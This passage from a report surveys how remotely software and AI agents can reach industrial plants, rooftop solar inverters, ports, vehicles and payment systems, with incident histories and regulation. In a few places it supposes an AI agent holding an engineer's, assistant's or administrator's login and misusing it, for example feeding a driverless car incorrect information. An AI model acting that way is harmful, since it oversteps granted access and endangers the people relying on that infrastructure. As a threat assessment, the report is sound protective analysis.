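Both systems were specialised programs with a fixed set of outputs. Google's system could choose a poor cooling setting, but it could not open an email or rewrite a controller's program. An AI agent with an engineer's login would not have such limits unless its owner added them.

CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may over time lose the skills they need to take over and run equipment manually, and may miss safety information that the AI has missed. An AI model can also become less accurate when a plant changes its production process, because the model's training data didn't include the new conditions.

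### Large regulated plants and small ones

Regulated sites protect remote access much better than unregulated ones, according to Christopher. They had about as many incidents in 2025, but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. Regulation may explain part of the difference, but regulated sites are probably also larger and richer, and the survey doesn't separate the two explanations.

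Even in a heavily regulated industry, smaller sites can go for years without rules on vendors' remote access. American grid rules class power stations and transmission sites as low-impact if an intruder there would pose less risk to the wider grid. A standard described by the US energy regulator (FERC, 2023) requires the owners of these sites to be able to detect malicious communications over a vendor's remote connection and to switch the connection off. It became enforceable only on 1 April 2026, and ABS Group calls it the first such requirement for vendors' access to low-impact sites.

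Some small owners without security staff are utilities that still run everything by hand, so an AI agent would have nothing to control. Others have a mobile modem that nobody monitors. Large companies also have gaps in their monitoring. Only 18% of respondents to Christopher's survey said their monitoring largely or fully covered their remote sites.

*Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Katulić, Sumina and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups with 11 people from four Croatian companies that build and maintain control systems. The participants thought that security practices differed between smaller and larger clients, and between domestic and foreign ones. They came across firewalls and encrypted connections more often than protection designed for industrial equipment. They also described a problem that surveys of owners could easily miss. Maintenance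 contracts, they said, often don't specify who should monitor a system or respond to an intrusion, so after the contractor hands over a plant, each side may assume that the other is watching it. Eleven people are too few to establish how common any of this is.

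## Energy devices and buildings managed from the cloud

People with solar panels on the roof usually have only a phone app, and the manufacturer runs the online service behind it. Through that service, one company can reach a huge number of small devices in other people's buildings. A water company, by contrast, has its own control room, though remote access may also let several outsiders, such as contractors, into a single plant.

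The best-documented example is the solar inverter, which converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) calls the inverter the "brain" of a solar or battery installation. The inverter regulates the flow of power and coordinates with equipment such as car chargers and heat pumps.

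### From the cloud to the device

In *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV describes how commands reach a home solar inverter. The inverter connects to the internet through the home's router or its own SIM card and uploads readings to the manufacturer's cloud. The owner and installer view readings or change settings through an app or website, and the cloud passes their commands to the inverter. Other companies, such as smart-home services, generally connect through the manufacturer's API, so the manufacturer decides what everyone else may do.

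A home battery often takes its commands through the same inverter. A smart thermostat receives a target temperature from its maker's cloud and controls the heating locally to reach it. The company that runs the charging network usually controls public car chargers and can start, stop or slow a charge. In larger buildings, a building management system runs the heating, ventilation and lighting, and a contractor can use a cloud service to supervise many buildings from one account. Some building controls also accept connections directly from the internet, so they appear in scans for exposed devices.

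Smart meters usually belong to the utility or grid company, whose central system collects readings by radio or mobile network. Many models contain a switch that lets the company cut off or restore a customer's supply without sending anyone, for example when a tenant moves out. Others have no such switch, so the number of smart meters in a country overstates how many homes utilities could disconnect remotely.

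Who can send commands to a solar installation depends largely on its size. DNV describes the usual arrangements as follows, though individual sites vary:

| Party | Homes and small businesses (under 1 MW) | Solar farms (over 1 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Yes | Usually no direct access once the plant is running |
| Owner | Normally only basic functions | Yes |
| Installer | Generally only its own installations | No access once the plant is running |
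| Operator of a virtual power plant | Yes | Yes |
| Grid operator | No direct access | Yes |

Solar farms therefore resemble the industrial plants with their own supervisory systems, but the farms still depend on the manufacturer for software updates. Grid operators are also gaining more control over smaller sites. According to SolarPower Europe, a recent German law will require installations as small as 100 kilowatts (kW) to accept remote control.

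An AI agent with a resident's login could adjust the energy devices in one home. An installer's account might cover every system the installer had fitted, and a manufacturer's administrator account might cover most of the inverters the company had ever sold.

### How a virtual power plant responds

A virtual power plant is a group of small devices that a company coordinates to help the grid as a power station would. Electrek's *EVs and batteries fuel the US VPP boom* lists solar panels, batteries, electric cars and smart thermostats among these devices, and says their owners get paid for taking part.

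Suppose a grid operator expects a shortage between 6 and 8 pm on a hot day. The operator asks an aggregator, a company that has enrolled 10,000 homes, to reduce demand by 20 megawatts (MW), an average of 2 kW per home.

The aggregator's software works out which devices can help. A car that isn't plugged in has no charging to pause, and a nearly empty battery can supply little energy. The software then sends commands, often through several manufacturers' APIs because the homes contain different brands, and each manufacturer's cloud relays the commands to its own devices.

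At 6 pm, thermostats let rooms warm by a degree or two, chargers pause and batteries start supplying power. Some devices are offline, and some residents turn their air conditioning back up. An aggregator can allow for this by enrolling more homes than it expects to need.

Afterwards, the aggregator or grid operator estimates how much electricity each home saved by comparing its metered use with a baseline. The baseline is an estimate of what the home would have used otherwise, often based on similar recent days. The aggregator is paid for the difference and passes some of the money on to the households.

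Residents consented when they enrolled, so nobody needs to approve individual commands. Once the grid operator makes its request, software can handle everything up to the payment.

The capacity of virtual power plants in North America grew by 13.7% in the year to 2025, from 33 to 37.5 gigawatts (GW) (Energy-Storage.news, *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024*, 2025, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie). The number of company deployments rose faster, by 33%, from 1,459 to 1,940. Ben Hertz-Shargel of Wood Mackenzie told the American Public Power Association that limits on utility programmes, changes in how markets credit capacity and other market barriers had held capacity back. S&P Global (2025) cites a Department of Energy figure of about 30 GW for the United States alone.

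Residential customers accounted for only 10.2% of the capacity that virtual power plants offered in wholesale markets, up from 8.8% a year earlier. Much of the rest comes from businesses, some of which reduce demand by having staff switch off machines. The totals therefore include reductions that an aggregator can request but can't carry out through software alone.

### How much inverter capacity manufacturers can manage

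Europe had about 337 GW of solar capacity in 2024, 65% of it on roofs, according to SolarPower Europe. Nobody knows exactly how much is connected to the internet. DNV assumed that 70% of home and small commercial systems were, but thought the true figure was above 90%, partly because some manufacturers limit the warranty on inverters that stay offline. If those percentages applied to all rooftop capacity, roughly 150 to 200 GW would be online.

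DNV also estimated how much capacity individual manufacturers could manage remotely in 2023. It concluded that seven could each reach more than 10 GW in Europe, and 13 could each reach more than 5 GW. Figures for installed capacity by manufacturer aren't readily available, so DNV used shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023 and assumed that each company could reach 70% of what it had sold. These counts are approximate, since taking 70% of the rounded shipment figures in the report gives six and 12 companies.

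The estimate is also closer to an upper bound than a measurement. DNV applied the 70% to both solar farms and rooftops, even though manufacturers usually lack direct access to the farms. It counted the ability to send software updates as remote access, and assumed that anyone with remote access could change settings, though it acknowledged that many brands restrict this.

A newer figure covers only Chinese manufacturers. *Analysis-EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, a June 2026 Reuters report by Abnett, Twidale and Chestney, puts the Chinese-made inverter capacity in Europe's grid at more than 200 GW. This is the installed capacity, not the amount that Chinese companies can control. Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, told Reuters that every manufacturer can reach its inverters over the internet, for instance to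 update their software. His group represents European competitors of the Chinese firms, but his description of how updates work agrees with DNV's.

Chinese manufacturers' share of Europe's inverter market is still rising. They supplied about 70% of Europe's inverters in recent years, according to Reuters, and over 80% of shipments in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie release in Energy Global. The EU's solar capacity is also growing, and reaches 816 GW by 2030 in SolarPower Europe's medium scenario.

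### Rules on foreign inverters

In April 2026, the European Commission stopped EU funding for solar and wind projects that use inverters from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban also covers battery storage, as ESS News reported in *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (2026). The Commission gave projects at an advanced stage until 1 November 2026, and refused to extend the deadline when investors and the renewable energy industry objected, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). Euronews reported in May that new contracts must include the full restrictions from April 2027, with a few possible exemptions.

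Estimates of the ban's effect differ widely. Reuters calculated that it would affect at least 14 GW of new solar capacity, more than a fifth of what the EU installs in a year. Wood Mackenzie expects it to affect just over 21 GW between 2027 and 2030, or about 5 GW a year. The ban does not cover inverters already in the grid, and the IEA expects it to miss most small rooftop systems, which are the ones manufacturers can most often control directly.

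The EU may go further. In April, the Commission told pv Europe that a revised Cybersecurity Act would allow it to ban high-risk suppliers' inverters from the whole EU market. By late November, however, member states had reportedly dropped a provision for designating entire countries as cybersecurity risks (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*, 2026). Chinese suppliers could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

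Lithuania restricts remote control itself, under rules that took effect in May 2025 and have applied to existing installations since May 2026, so some owners have to refit their equipment. Reuters reports that the country has moved to block Chinese suppliers' remote access to control systems. SolarPower Europe describes a Lithuanian approach in which high-risk companies rely on another firm for remote maintenance and updates. Poland is considering its own measures, and its state secretary for energy has said that a confirmed threat should lead to a total ban.

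A US defence law of December 2025 bars the use of its funds to buy inverters from certain countries, including China. In July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, added all foreign-produced inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. It cited, among other reasons, an official finding that remote connections could let foreign firms turn inverters off. In August, the FCC narrowed the listing to inverters that work in parallel with the grid and contain or can accept a wired or wireless component for remote communication. It also exempted products that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit.

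The American listing mainly affects new models. Martin (2026), in *Foreign Inverter Ban*, explains that it doesn't apply to models the FCC had already authorised or require anyone to remove installed inverters. Authorised devices can keep receiving software updates until at least January 2029, according to the law firm Steptoe. Ending the updates sooner would have closed one route into the devices but left known security flaws unfixed.

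Since 2025, India has required inverters in a subsidised rooftop solar programme to send data only to servers in India. That gives Indian authorities jurisdiction over the servers, but staff abroad could still log in to them unless another rule prevents it. According to PV Tech, China does not allow remote control of devices in its networks. This presumably means control by outsiders, since a grid company has to operate its own equipment.

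The Chinese manufacturer Sungrow told Reuters that it strictly complies with EU regulations and builds cybersecurity into its systems. Huawei did not immediately respond, and China's commerce ministry said it "refuses to accept" the EU restriction. European manufacturers stand to gain from the rules and mostly support them. The Austrian company Fronius wants the EU to keep such inverters off the public grid altogether, and the ESMC (2026), Podewils' association, says Western factories can already meet demand. The Czech Solar Association, whose members include Huawei, expects Czech installations to fall by at least two-thirds over the next few years. Wood Mackenzie forecasts a reduction of at least 5% in Central and Eastern Europe through 2030.

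A European inverter with a vendor cloud is as reachable over the network as a Chinese one, so switching suppliers matters mainly if the concern is that a manufacturer or its government would misuse its access. An intruder, or an AI agent that had obtained an administrator's login, could use either company's cloud.

The EU's general cybersecurity rules apply whatever the country of origin. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. The Act's main product requirements apply from December 2027. SolarPower Europe points out that solar equipment falls into the Act's default category, in which manufacturers can assess their own compliance. The NIS2 directive on essential services doesn't directly cover homeowners with rooftop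 panels.

### Limits, delays and local control

Some protection is built into the devices. European standards require an inverter to disconnect automatically if the grid's voltage or frequency leaves a set range, and to stop feeding the grid during a power cut. A car charger or battery can reject a command that would exceed its safe current. These limits are most useful when no one can change them from the cloud. SolarPower Europe notes that many of an inverter's grid settings can be adjusted remotely, so a manufacturer that wants to prevent remote changes to a limit has to build it into the hardware or require a technician to change it on site.

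Staggering the response reduces the effect of a mistaken command. Each device waits a short random time before acting, so thousands of them don't switch in the same second, and the operator has a chance to notice the error and cancel the command. The delay also makes a virtual power plant slower to respond in an emergency.

Other safeguards apply to the companies that send the commands. In 2024, SolarPower Europe proposed that the EU or national governments introduce a security layer to monitor commands from manufacturers and aggregators (pv magazine, *SolarPower Europe calls for stronger cybersecurity measures*, 2024). Its later report with DNV recommends that companies control large groups of devices only from places with security equivalent to the EU's, an approach based on European data protection law.

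Residents can often override a command by turning a thermostat back or disconnecting a charger. Many inverters also have a built-in control panel, and technicians can connect a laptop to them directly. These methods work well for one house, but no manufacturer has enough technicians to visit a million homes in a day, and many residents wouldn't notice that their inverter's settings had changed. A water company, by contrast, can send staff to run a few dozen pump stations by hand.

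## Ports, vehicles, aviation and freight

Control of freight and passenger transport is split between an information layer, which holds bookings, customs entries, dispatch instructions and warehouse orders, and a machine layer of cranes, trains, ships, lorries and aircraft. Software runs almost all of the information layer, often across company boundaries, since one shipment may involve an exporter, a shipping line, two ports, two customs services and several hauliers. In the machine layer, some equipment takes commands over a network, while some still needs a person at the controls.

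### One container, from booking to delivery

Suppose a furniture maker in Vietnam sells a container of chairs to a shop chain in the Netherlands. A typical journey looks like this, though ports and companies differ:

| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | The exporter's software reserves space on a ship | API call |
| Packing and trip to port | Workers fill the container and a driver takes it to the port | Human |
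| Export declaration | A broker's software files it, and customs software clears it or selects it for inspection | API call, then an officer if selected |
| Port gate | Cameras read the container's number and the terminal's software checks the booking | Automated machine |
| Loading | A crane operator lifts the container aboard and dockworkers secure it | Human |
| Voyage | Officers keep watch while an autopilot holds the course | Human, with automated steering |
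| Unloading | An operator works the crane, from its cab or from a desk | Human |
| Terminal yard | Driverless vehicles and cranes stack the container | Automated machine, at some terminals |
| Collection | The haulier's software books a time slot | API call |
| Trip to warehouse | A driver collects the container | Human |
| Warehouse | Workers empty the container and robots carry the goods into storage | Human, then automated machine |
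| Invoice | Software records the delivery and sends the bill | API call |

The people listed in the table mostly follow instructions from software. The crane operator lifts whichever container the terminal's system lists next, and the driver goes to the address shown on a phone. Changing the records can therefore redirect a container even where no software controls the crane or the lorry.

### Terminals, ships and control towers

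*Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, from the website of the textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*, counted 76 terminals with some automation out of about 850 worldwide, or 9%. They are larger than average and cover 14.7% of the total terminal area. At 50 of the 76, only the cranes that stack containers in the yard are automated. Fully automated terminals also move containers between the ship and the yard without drivers, and a few have automated or remote-controlled cranes for loading and unloading ships.

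Growth since 2022 is harder to judge. The textbook's *Fully and Semi Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2022* counted 68 automated terminals in mid-2022, eight fewer than in 2025. But PortEconomics' *Container terminal automation* (2022) used a dataset of 63, and that difference of five is large compared with an apparent growth of eight over three years. The textbook says both of its counts are probably incomplete. It also gives the automated share of terminals in 2022 as 7.3%, but 68 out of about 800 is 8.5%, so the share may hardly have risen.

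Remotely operated ships are still mostly at the trial stage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, says in *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) that the number of crewless or remotely operated ships is limited and the number of successful trials is growing, but it gives no total. A Japanese project aiming for commercial use is running trials with four ships and two remote centres.

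Remote air traffic towers are in daily use. Cameras at the airport reproduce the view from a tower window on screens elsewhere, and ICAO (2025), the UN's aviation agency, treats remote towers as another way of providing the same service. In 2021, London City became the first major international airport to rely entirely on a remote tower, according to FLYING's *Coalition Pushes for Remote and Digital Air Traffic Control Towers*. Its controllers work about two hours' drive away. FLYING also cites a controllers' federation that listed more than 40 remote towers in 2023, including 14 in Norway, but that total includes towers still planned or in development.

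*Remote towers*, by Kongsberg, which helped to develop the Norwegian system, reports that one centre in Bodø managed 14 airports in April 2025, with seven more due within two to three years. Belgium plans to control Liège and Charleroi airports from a single centre starting in 2027, according to skeyes' *Digital towers*.

A remote tower brings air traffic control for many airports into one building, but it doesn't connect the aircraft to the network. Controllers still direct pilots mostly by voice over the radio, and the pilots fly the aircraft.

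### Cars, lorries and warehouse robots

Many new cars and lorries have a mobile connection through which the manufacturer can install software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in the United States and supplied the remedy as a software update, without garage visits. This access is similar to the access an inverter manufacturer has through its vendor cloud, although most cars have a driver who can intervene by braking.

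Totals for connected vehicles are a poor measure of how many can be operated remotely, because they often combine cars that accept new driving software with cars that only update their maps. Figures for lorries tend to count tracking subscriptions, but a tracker that reports a lorry's position usually can't stop the lorry. Counts of warehouse robots also combine machines with very different abilities. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, but one company's running total is a poor guide to warehouses in general.

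Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 3,000 cars in February 2026 and 4,000 in October, and it plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, the company's busiest month in the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

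These cars still get help from people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that when the right action is unclear, the car sends a question to a remote assistant, and its software can use or reject the answer. Assistants don't watch the cars continuously. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, the company told Senator Edward J. Markey for his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

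Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That is too few people to be driving the whole fleet. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) takes the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, but if each question took a minute, 70 assistants could answer 4,200 an hour, more than one per car. Only the companies know how often their cars ask for help, and all seven that Markey's office asked refused to disclose it.

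The companies also told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An AI agent with an assistant's login could presumably give a car incorrect information too, though it would have less control than someone able to change the driving software. Several companies also design their cars to pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time.

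### What freight companies let AI agents do

C.H. Robinson (2026), an American company that arranges transport for other businesses, reported in May 2026 that it had hundreds of AI agents. In January it had reported more than 30. Some of the increase may come from a change in what the company counts as an agent.

C.H. Robinson's quoting agent works without approval for each price. When a customer emails a request, the agent gets a price from the company's pricing engine and replies in about 32 seconds. Employees set the pricing strategy beforehand and give feedback afterwards. The company says other agents process orders in 90 seconds and book appointments across 42,000 locations. When a lorry misses a pickup, two agents working together can make 100 phone calls and 100 decisions at the same time.

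The emails and phone calls were among the last parts of the information layer that needed a person, because software couldn't reach a small haulier that had a telephone but no API. An agent that can hold a phone conversation can reach that haulier without the haulier installing anything.

None of the tasks that C.H. Robinson describes gives an agent control of a vehicle. A bad quote can lose money and a bad appointment can send a driver on a wasted trip, but people can correct both mistakes. The company publishes figures on speed and volume but not on its agents' error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much its staff have to correct.

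C.H. Robinson's AI agents still did a modest share of its work in 2025. Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* reported that they had performed just over 3 million tasks in total, including more than a million quotes and a million orders. The company manages 37 million shipments a year, and each one involves several tasks.

### When the information layer stops

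In June 2017, malware spread through the network of Maersk, the Danish shipping group. Maersk shut down several systems to contain it, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. The ships and cranes were intact, but the company couldn't take new orders, and congestion built up at some of its 76 port terminals, as Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) reported.

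Maersk's Rotterdam terminal stood idle for a few days. According to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*, the annual report put the loss at $250 million to $300 million. That was about 1% of that year's turnover. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that the company rebuilt its computer systems in ten days, and that staff working by hand moved about 80% of the usual volume during that time.

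Ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, caused a similar failure at the port of Nagoya in Japan at 6:30 am on 4 July 2023. One computer system coordinated the cranes and gates at all five of the port's container terminals. According to *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会の設置と進捗* (2023), a presentation by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), the terminals closed their gates to lorries but kept loading and unloading ships using paper records. Over three days, the failure disrupted the schedules of 37 ships and the movement of about 20,000 containers. Toyota could still ship new cars, but not its usual flow of parts, according to Port Technology's *Port of Nagoya recovers from ransomware attack*.

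The ministry doesn't explain why paper worked for the ships and not for the gates, but it's probably because a ship's cargo follows one plan, whereas gate staff handle thousands of separate collections and have to match each lorry to a container in the stacks. The system was running again by 7:30 am on 6 July, but the first terminals didn't reopen their gates until after 3 pm, because staff had to enter data before lorries could come in. Normal service returned the next day.

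In September 2025, ransomware disabled airport check-in and boarding software supplied by Collins Aerospace. Bloomberg's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025) reported that self-service kiosks and bag-drop machines went offline. Staff wrote boarding passes by hand and tracked baggage on whiteboards, according to Rolls-Royce's *The hard questions organisations must ask before the next ‘black-screen day’*. Airlines cancelled flights even though the software played no part in flying the aircraft.

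Brussels, which could only check in and board passengers manually, was disrupted for a long time. It cancelled 25 of 234 departures on the Saturday and 50 of 257 on the Sunday, according to TechNadu's *European Airports Face Disruption, Check-in Systems Issues After Cyberattack*. DW's *What do we know about the airport security disruptions?* reports that half of Sunday's flights were cancelled, but TechNadu's exact counts seem more credible. Brussels began installing a replacement system on 29 September, ten days after the attack, according to a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Berlin cut its connections to the affected systems and by Sunday was reporting delays no worse than normal.

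The intruders in these cases stopped machines without sending them commands, so an attacker may not need access to a port's cranes to halt it. The incidents also suggest that the damage is usually temporary, because people can do some of the work on paper and the machines still function once the records are restored. Some attacks do target equipment, as with the March 2026 attempt on Jordan's wheat silos.

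In response to the system failure at Nagoya's container terminal, a Japanese government committee recommended in January 2024 that the state review port operators' information security as part of their business plans, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *名古屋港コンテナターミナルのシステム障害を受けた対応*. It also proposed adding ports to the country's list of critical infrastructure.

### Who the rules still require

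IMO's code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect as a voluntary standard on 1 July 2026, calls for one human master for every ship, even a ship with no crew. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), allows software to handle any part of navigation, from planning the voyage to avoiding collisions. But the master is responsible for the ship at all times and should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote centre if nobody is on board, but otherwise should be on the ship.

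Under the code, the navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan until the master approves it. The code sets no such condition for steering around another ship, presumably because there might not be time. Whoever is in control should be able to override the navigation system immediately, by a simple means that works independently of it. A ship that loses contact after a security incident should enter a fallback state chosen in advance and stay in it until secure communication is restored.

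Governments don't have to apply any of this yet. IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. According to IMO, several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

Aviation has stricter rules. US regulations require at least two pilots on an airline flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not yet approved any remote tower design. The FAA shut down a trial tower in Virginia in 2023, according to FLYING. Where remote towers are in use, human controllers still direct the air traffic.

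Rules for driverless cars are much looser. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States, so each company decides how much delay is acceptable and where its assistants may work. Half of Waymo's assistants are overseas and need only a local driving licence. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, but has since relaxed the rule. A fleet of 20,000 cars would need more than 6,600 operators on duty at one per three cars, compared with about 470 at Waymo's ratio from February.

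People also still inspect ships and cargo. Customs officers open the containers that software selects, and IMO's code calls for surveys of both the autonomous ship and its remote centre. However, IMO allowed remote inspection techniques for bulk carriers at its May 2026 meeting, according to ABS's *Brief* (2026), so a surveyor may be able to examine a cargo hold by camera instead of climbing into it.

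## Payments, trading and banking interfaces

Software commands take effect more directly in finance than in any other sector. Money in a bank account is an entry in the bank's records, so a payment has happened once software changes the entry. Most shares are also database entries. A command to a crane or a pump, by contrast, still has to move something heavy. Banks and brokers also build their systems to take commands from outside, behind a login, so isolation from outside networks protects their customers less than it protects a pump. Customers are protected mainly by checks made before the records change.

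### From instruction to settlement

Suppose the Dutch shop chain that bought the container of chairs owes a haulier €4,000 and pays by instant transfer. The steps usually look like this:

| Step | Who or what acts | Can the shop still stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting software prepares the payment | API call | Yes |
| The bank compares the haulier's name with the account number | Automatic check | Yes |
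| An employee approves the payment and proves their identity, often with a phone | Human | Yes |
| A second employee approves it, if the company or bank requires this | Human | Yes |
| The bank checks the balance, the payment limit and signs of fraud | Automatic check | Rarely |
| The haulier's bank credits the money, within ten seconds of the order | Automatic | No |

After the last step, the shop can ask its bank to request the money back, but the haulier generally has to agree. Card payments are easier to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a purchase weeks later, and the merchant may have to return the money.

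An order for shares becomes binding even sooner. When an investor orders 100 shares through an app, the broker's software checks that the account can cover the order and that its size and price are within set limits. The exchange's computers then match the order with a seller's, often in less than a thousandth of a second, and normally no person approves it. Once the orders are matched, the investor owes the money, and the exchange will cancel the trade only in narrow cases, such as an obviously wrong price.

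Settlement, the exchange of shares for money, happens one business day after the trade in the United States and two days after in the EU and Britain, which plan to switch to one in October 2027. In the meantime, a central counterparty stands between buyer and seller in case either fails to deliver. A securities depository then ensures the transfer, as the Bank of England explains in its annual report on these institutions. The delay gives firms time to correct their records and find the money or shares, but it doesn't let a buyer back out of the trade.

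### How much moves this way

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, handled about 1.5 million payments worth $38 billion in 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, it handled about 2.1 million worth roughly $246 billion, according to the Fed. The average payment therefore rose from about $25,000 to more than $110,000. The Fed raised the maximum payment from $500,000 to $10 million during 2025.

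FedNow still handles far fewer payments than Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank. Pix handled more than 63 billion payments in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023. In an average hour of 2024, it handled more payments than FedNow did all year. Since October 2025, the law has required euro-area banks that offer ordinary transfers to send instant ones too, and to charge no more for them.

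Open banking lets another company's software read a customer's account or start a payment through the bank's API, if the customer consents. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the British standard, counted about 224 million such payments in 2024, up from about 130 million in 2023. Software made more than a billion API calls a month, so fewer than one in 50 completed a payment, and most of the others only read data.

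Stablecoins are digital tokens that their issuers promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put stablecoin trading at $23 trillion in 2024, up 90% in a year. But an IMF working paper that tried to trace payments within and between world regions found only about $2 trillion. The larger figure includes a lot of trading in other cryptocurrencies, so it's a poor measure of how many people or programs pay for things with stablecoins.

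Computers match nearly all orders on the large stock exchanges. Currency markets are less automated, but more than half of their trading is electronic. Currency trading averaged $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025, 28% more than three years earlier, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

All these totals include payments and trades that people made by tapping a screen, so they show how much value a software command can reach but are very little help in estimating how much moves without a person deciding on the transaction.

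### How AI agents get permission to spend

The simplest way to let an AI agent pay is to give it the customer's password, but then the bank can't distinguish the agent from the customer. Card networks are building an alternative based on tokens, which are substitute card numbers that work only under set conditions, such as for one agent at one shop, up to a fixed amount. *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, argues that control of the transaction matters more than control of the shopping assistant. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, in November 2026.

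AI companies have their own payment schemes. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched a checkout inside ChatGPT for American users. The shopper confirmed each purchase, and the payment token covered only that shop and that amount. That same month, Google announced a protocol that also allows purchases while the shopper is away. The shopper signs a digital mandate in advance, stating what the agent may buy and under what conditions, and the agent presents it when it pays.

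Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that payment companies are moving quickly on agent payments while consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects people to gain confidence by using agents, and doesn't think they will give agents unrestricted purchasing authority at first, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026).

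Variable recurring payments, a feature of British open banking, could suit AI agents well, though their designers had other uses in mind. The customer approves a payee once and sets a maximum for each payment and each month. Software can then make payments within those limits without further approval.

Some brokers accept orders from agents too. Alpaca, an American broker, publishes an MCP server through which an agent can buy and sell shares, and users can try it with simulated money first. When the Indian broker Zerodha launched its hosted MCP server in 2025, it let agents read a portfolio but not place orders.

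Cryptocurrency wallets need the least cooperation from a bank. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a scheme in 2025 in which an agent requests data from a website, the site replies with a price, and the agent pays in stablecoin and gets the data. In February 2026, Coinbase launched wallets for agents, with caps that the owner sets for each transaction and session. The number of published payment tools for agents is also growing.

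The four routes give customers different protection:

| Route | What usually limits the agent | If the agent makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Card token | The shop and amount tied to the token | The cardholder can dispute the purchase, but the rules on who finally pays are unsettled |
| Recurring open-banking payment | The customer's caps for one payee | The bank refunds unauthorised payments, but it may be unclear what the customer authorised |
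| Broker's API | The account balance and the broker's risk limits | The customer normally bears the loss |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | The owner's caps and the wallet's balance | The owner normally bears the loss and has no right to recall the payment |

Liability is the least developed part of these schemes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper told the agent to buy. If a customer allowed an agent to spend €100 on shoes and it spent €300, the customer and the bank could each have a reasonable case. American law protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, but generally not when they gave someone their login and that person did more than they allowed. Courts haven't settled whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

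Freshfields, a law firm, warned in May 2026 that payment companies' total exposure could be significant because agents can authorise payments quickly and at scale. It suggested agreeing with agents' developers how to share any losses. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is working with the Treasury on whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

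### What agents do inside financial companies

The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey in October 2026 that asked companies how much freedom they give their agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 companies answered the detailed questions:

| Use of AI agents | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
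| Acting alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% represents about two companies. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. The companies reported on themselves, and those that chose to answer may differ from those that did not.

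JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the biggest traders, don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. This restriction doesn't cover conventional algorithms, which have bought and sold shares for decades without approval for each order.

Smaller technology companies may be adopting agents faster. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey which found that about 21% of financial companies had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. The law firm thinks most of these are probably young financial technology companies using products with regulatory rules and risk limits built in.

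### What the checks catch and miss

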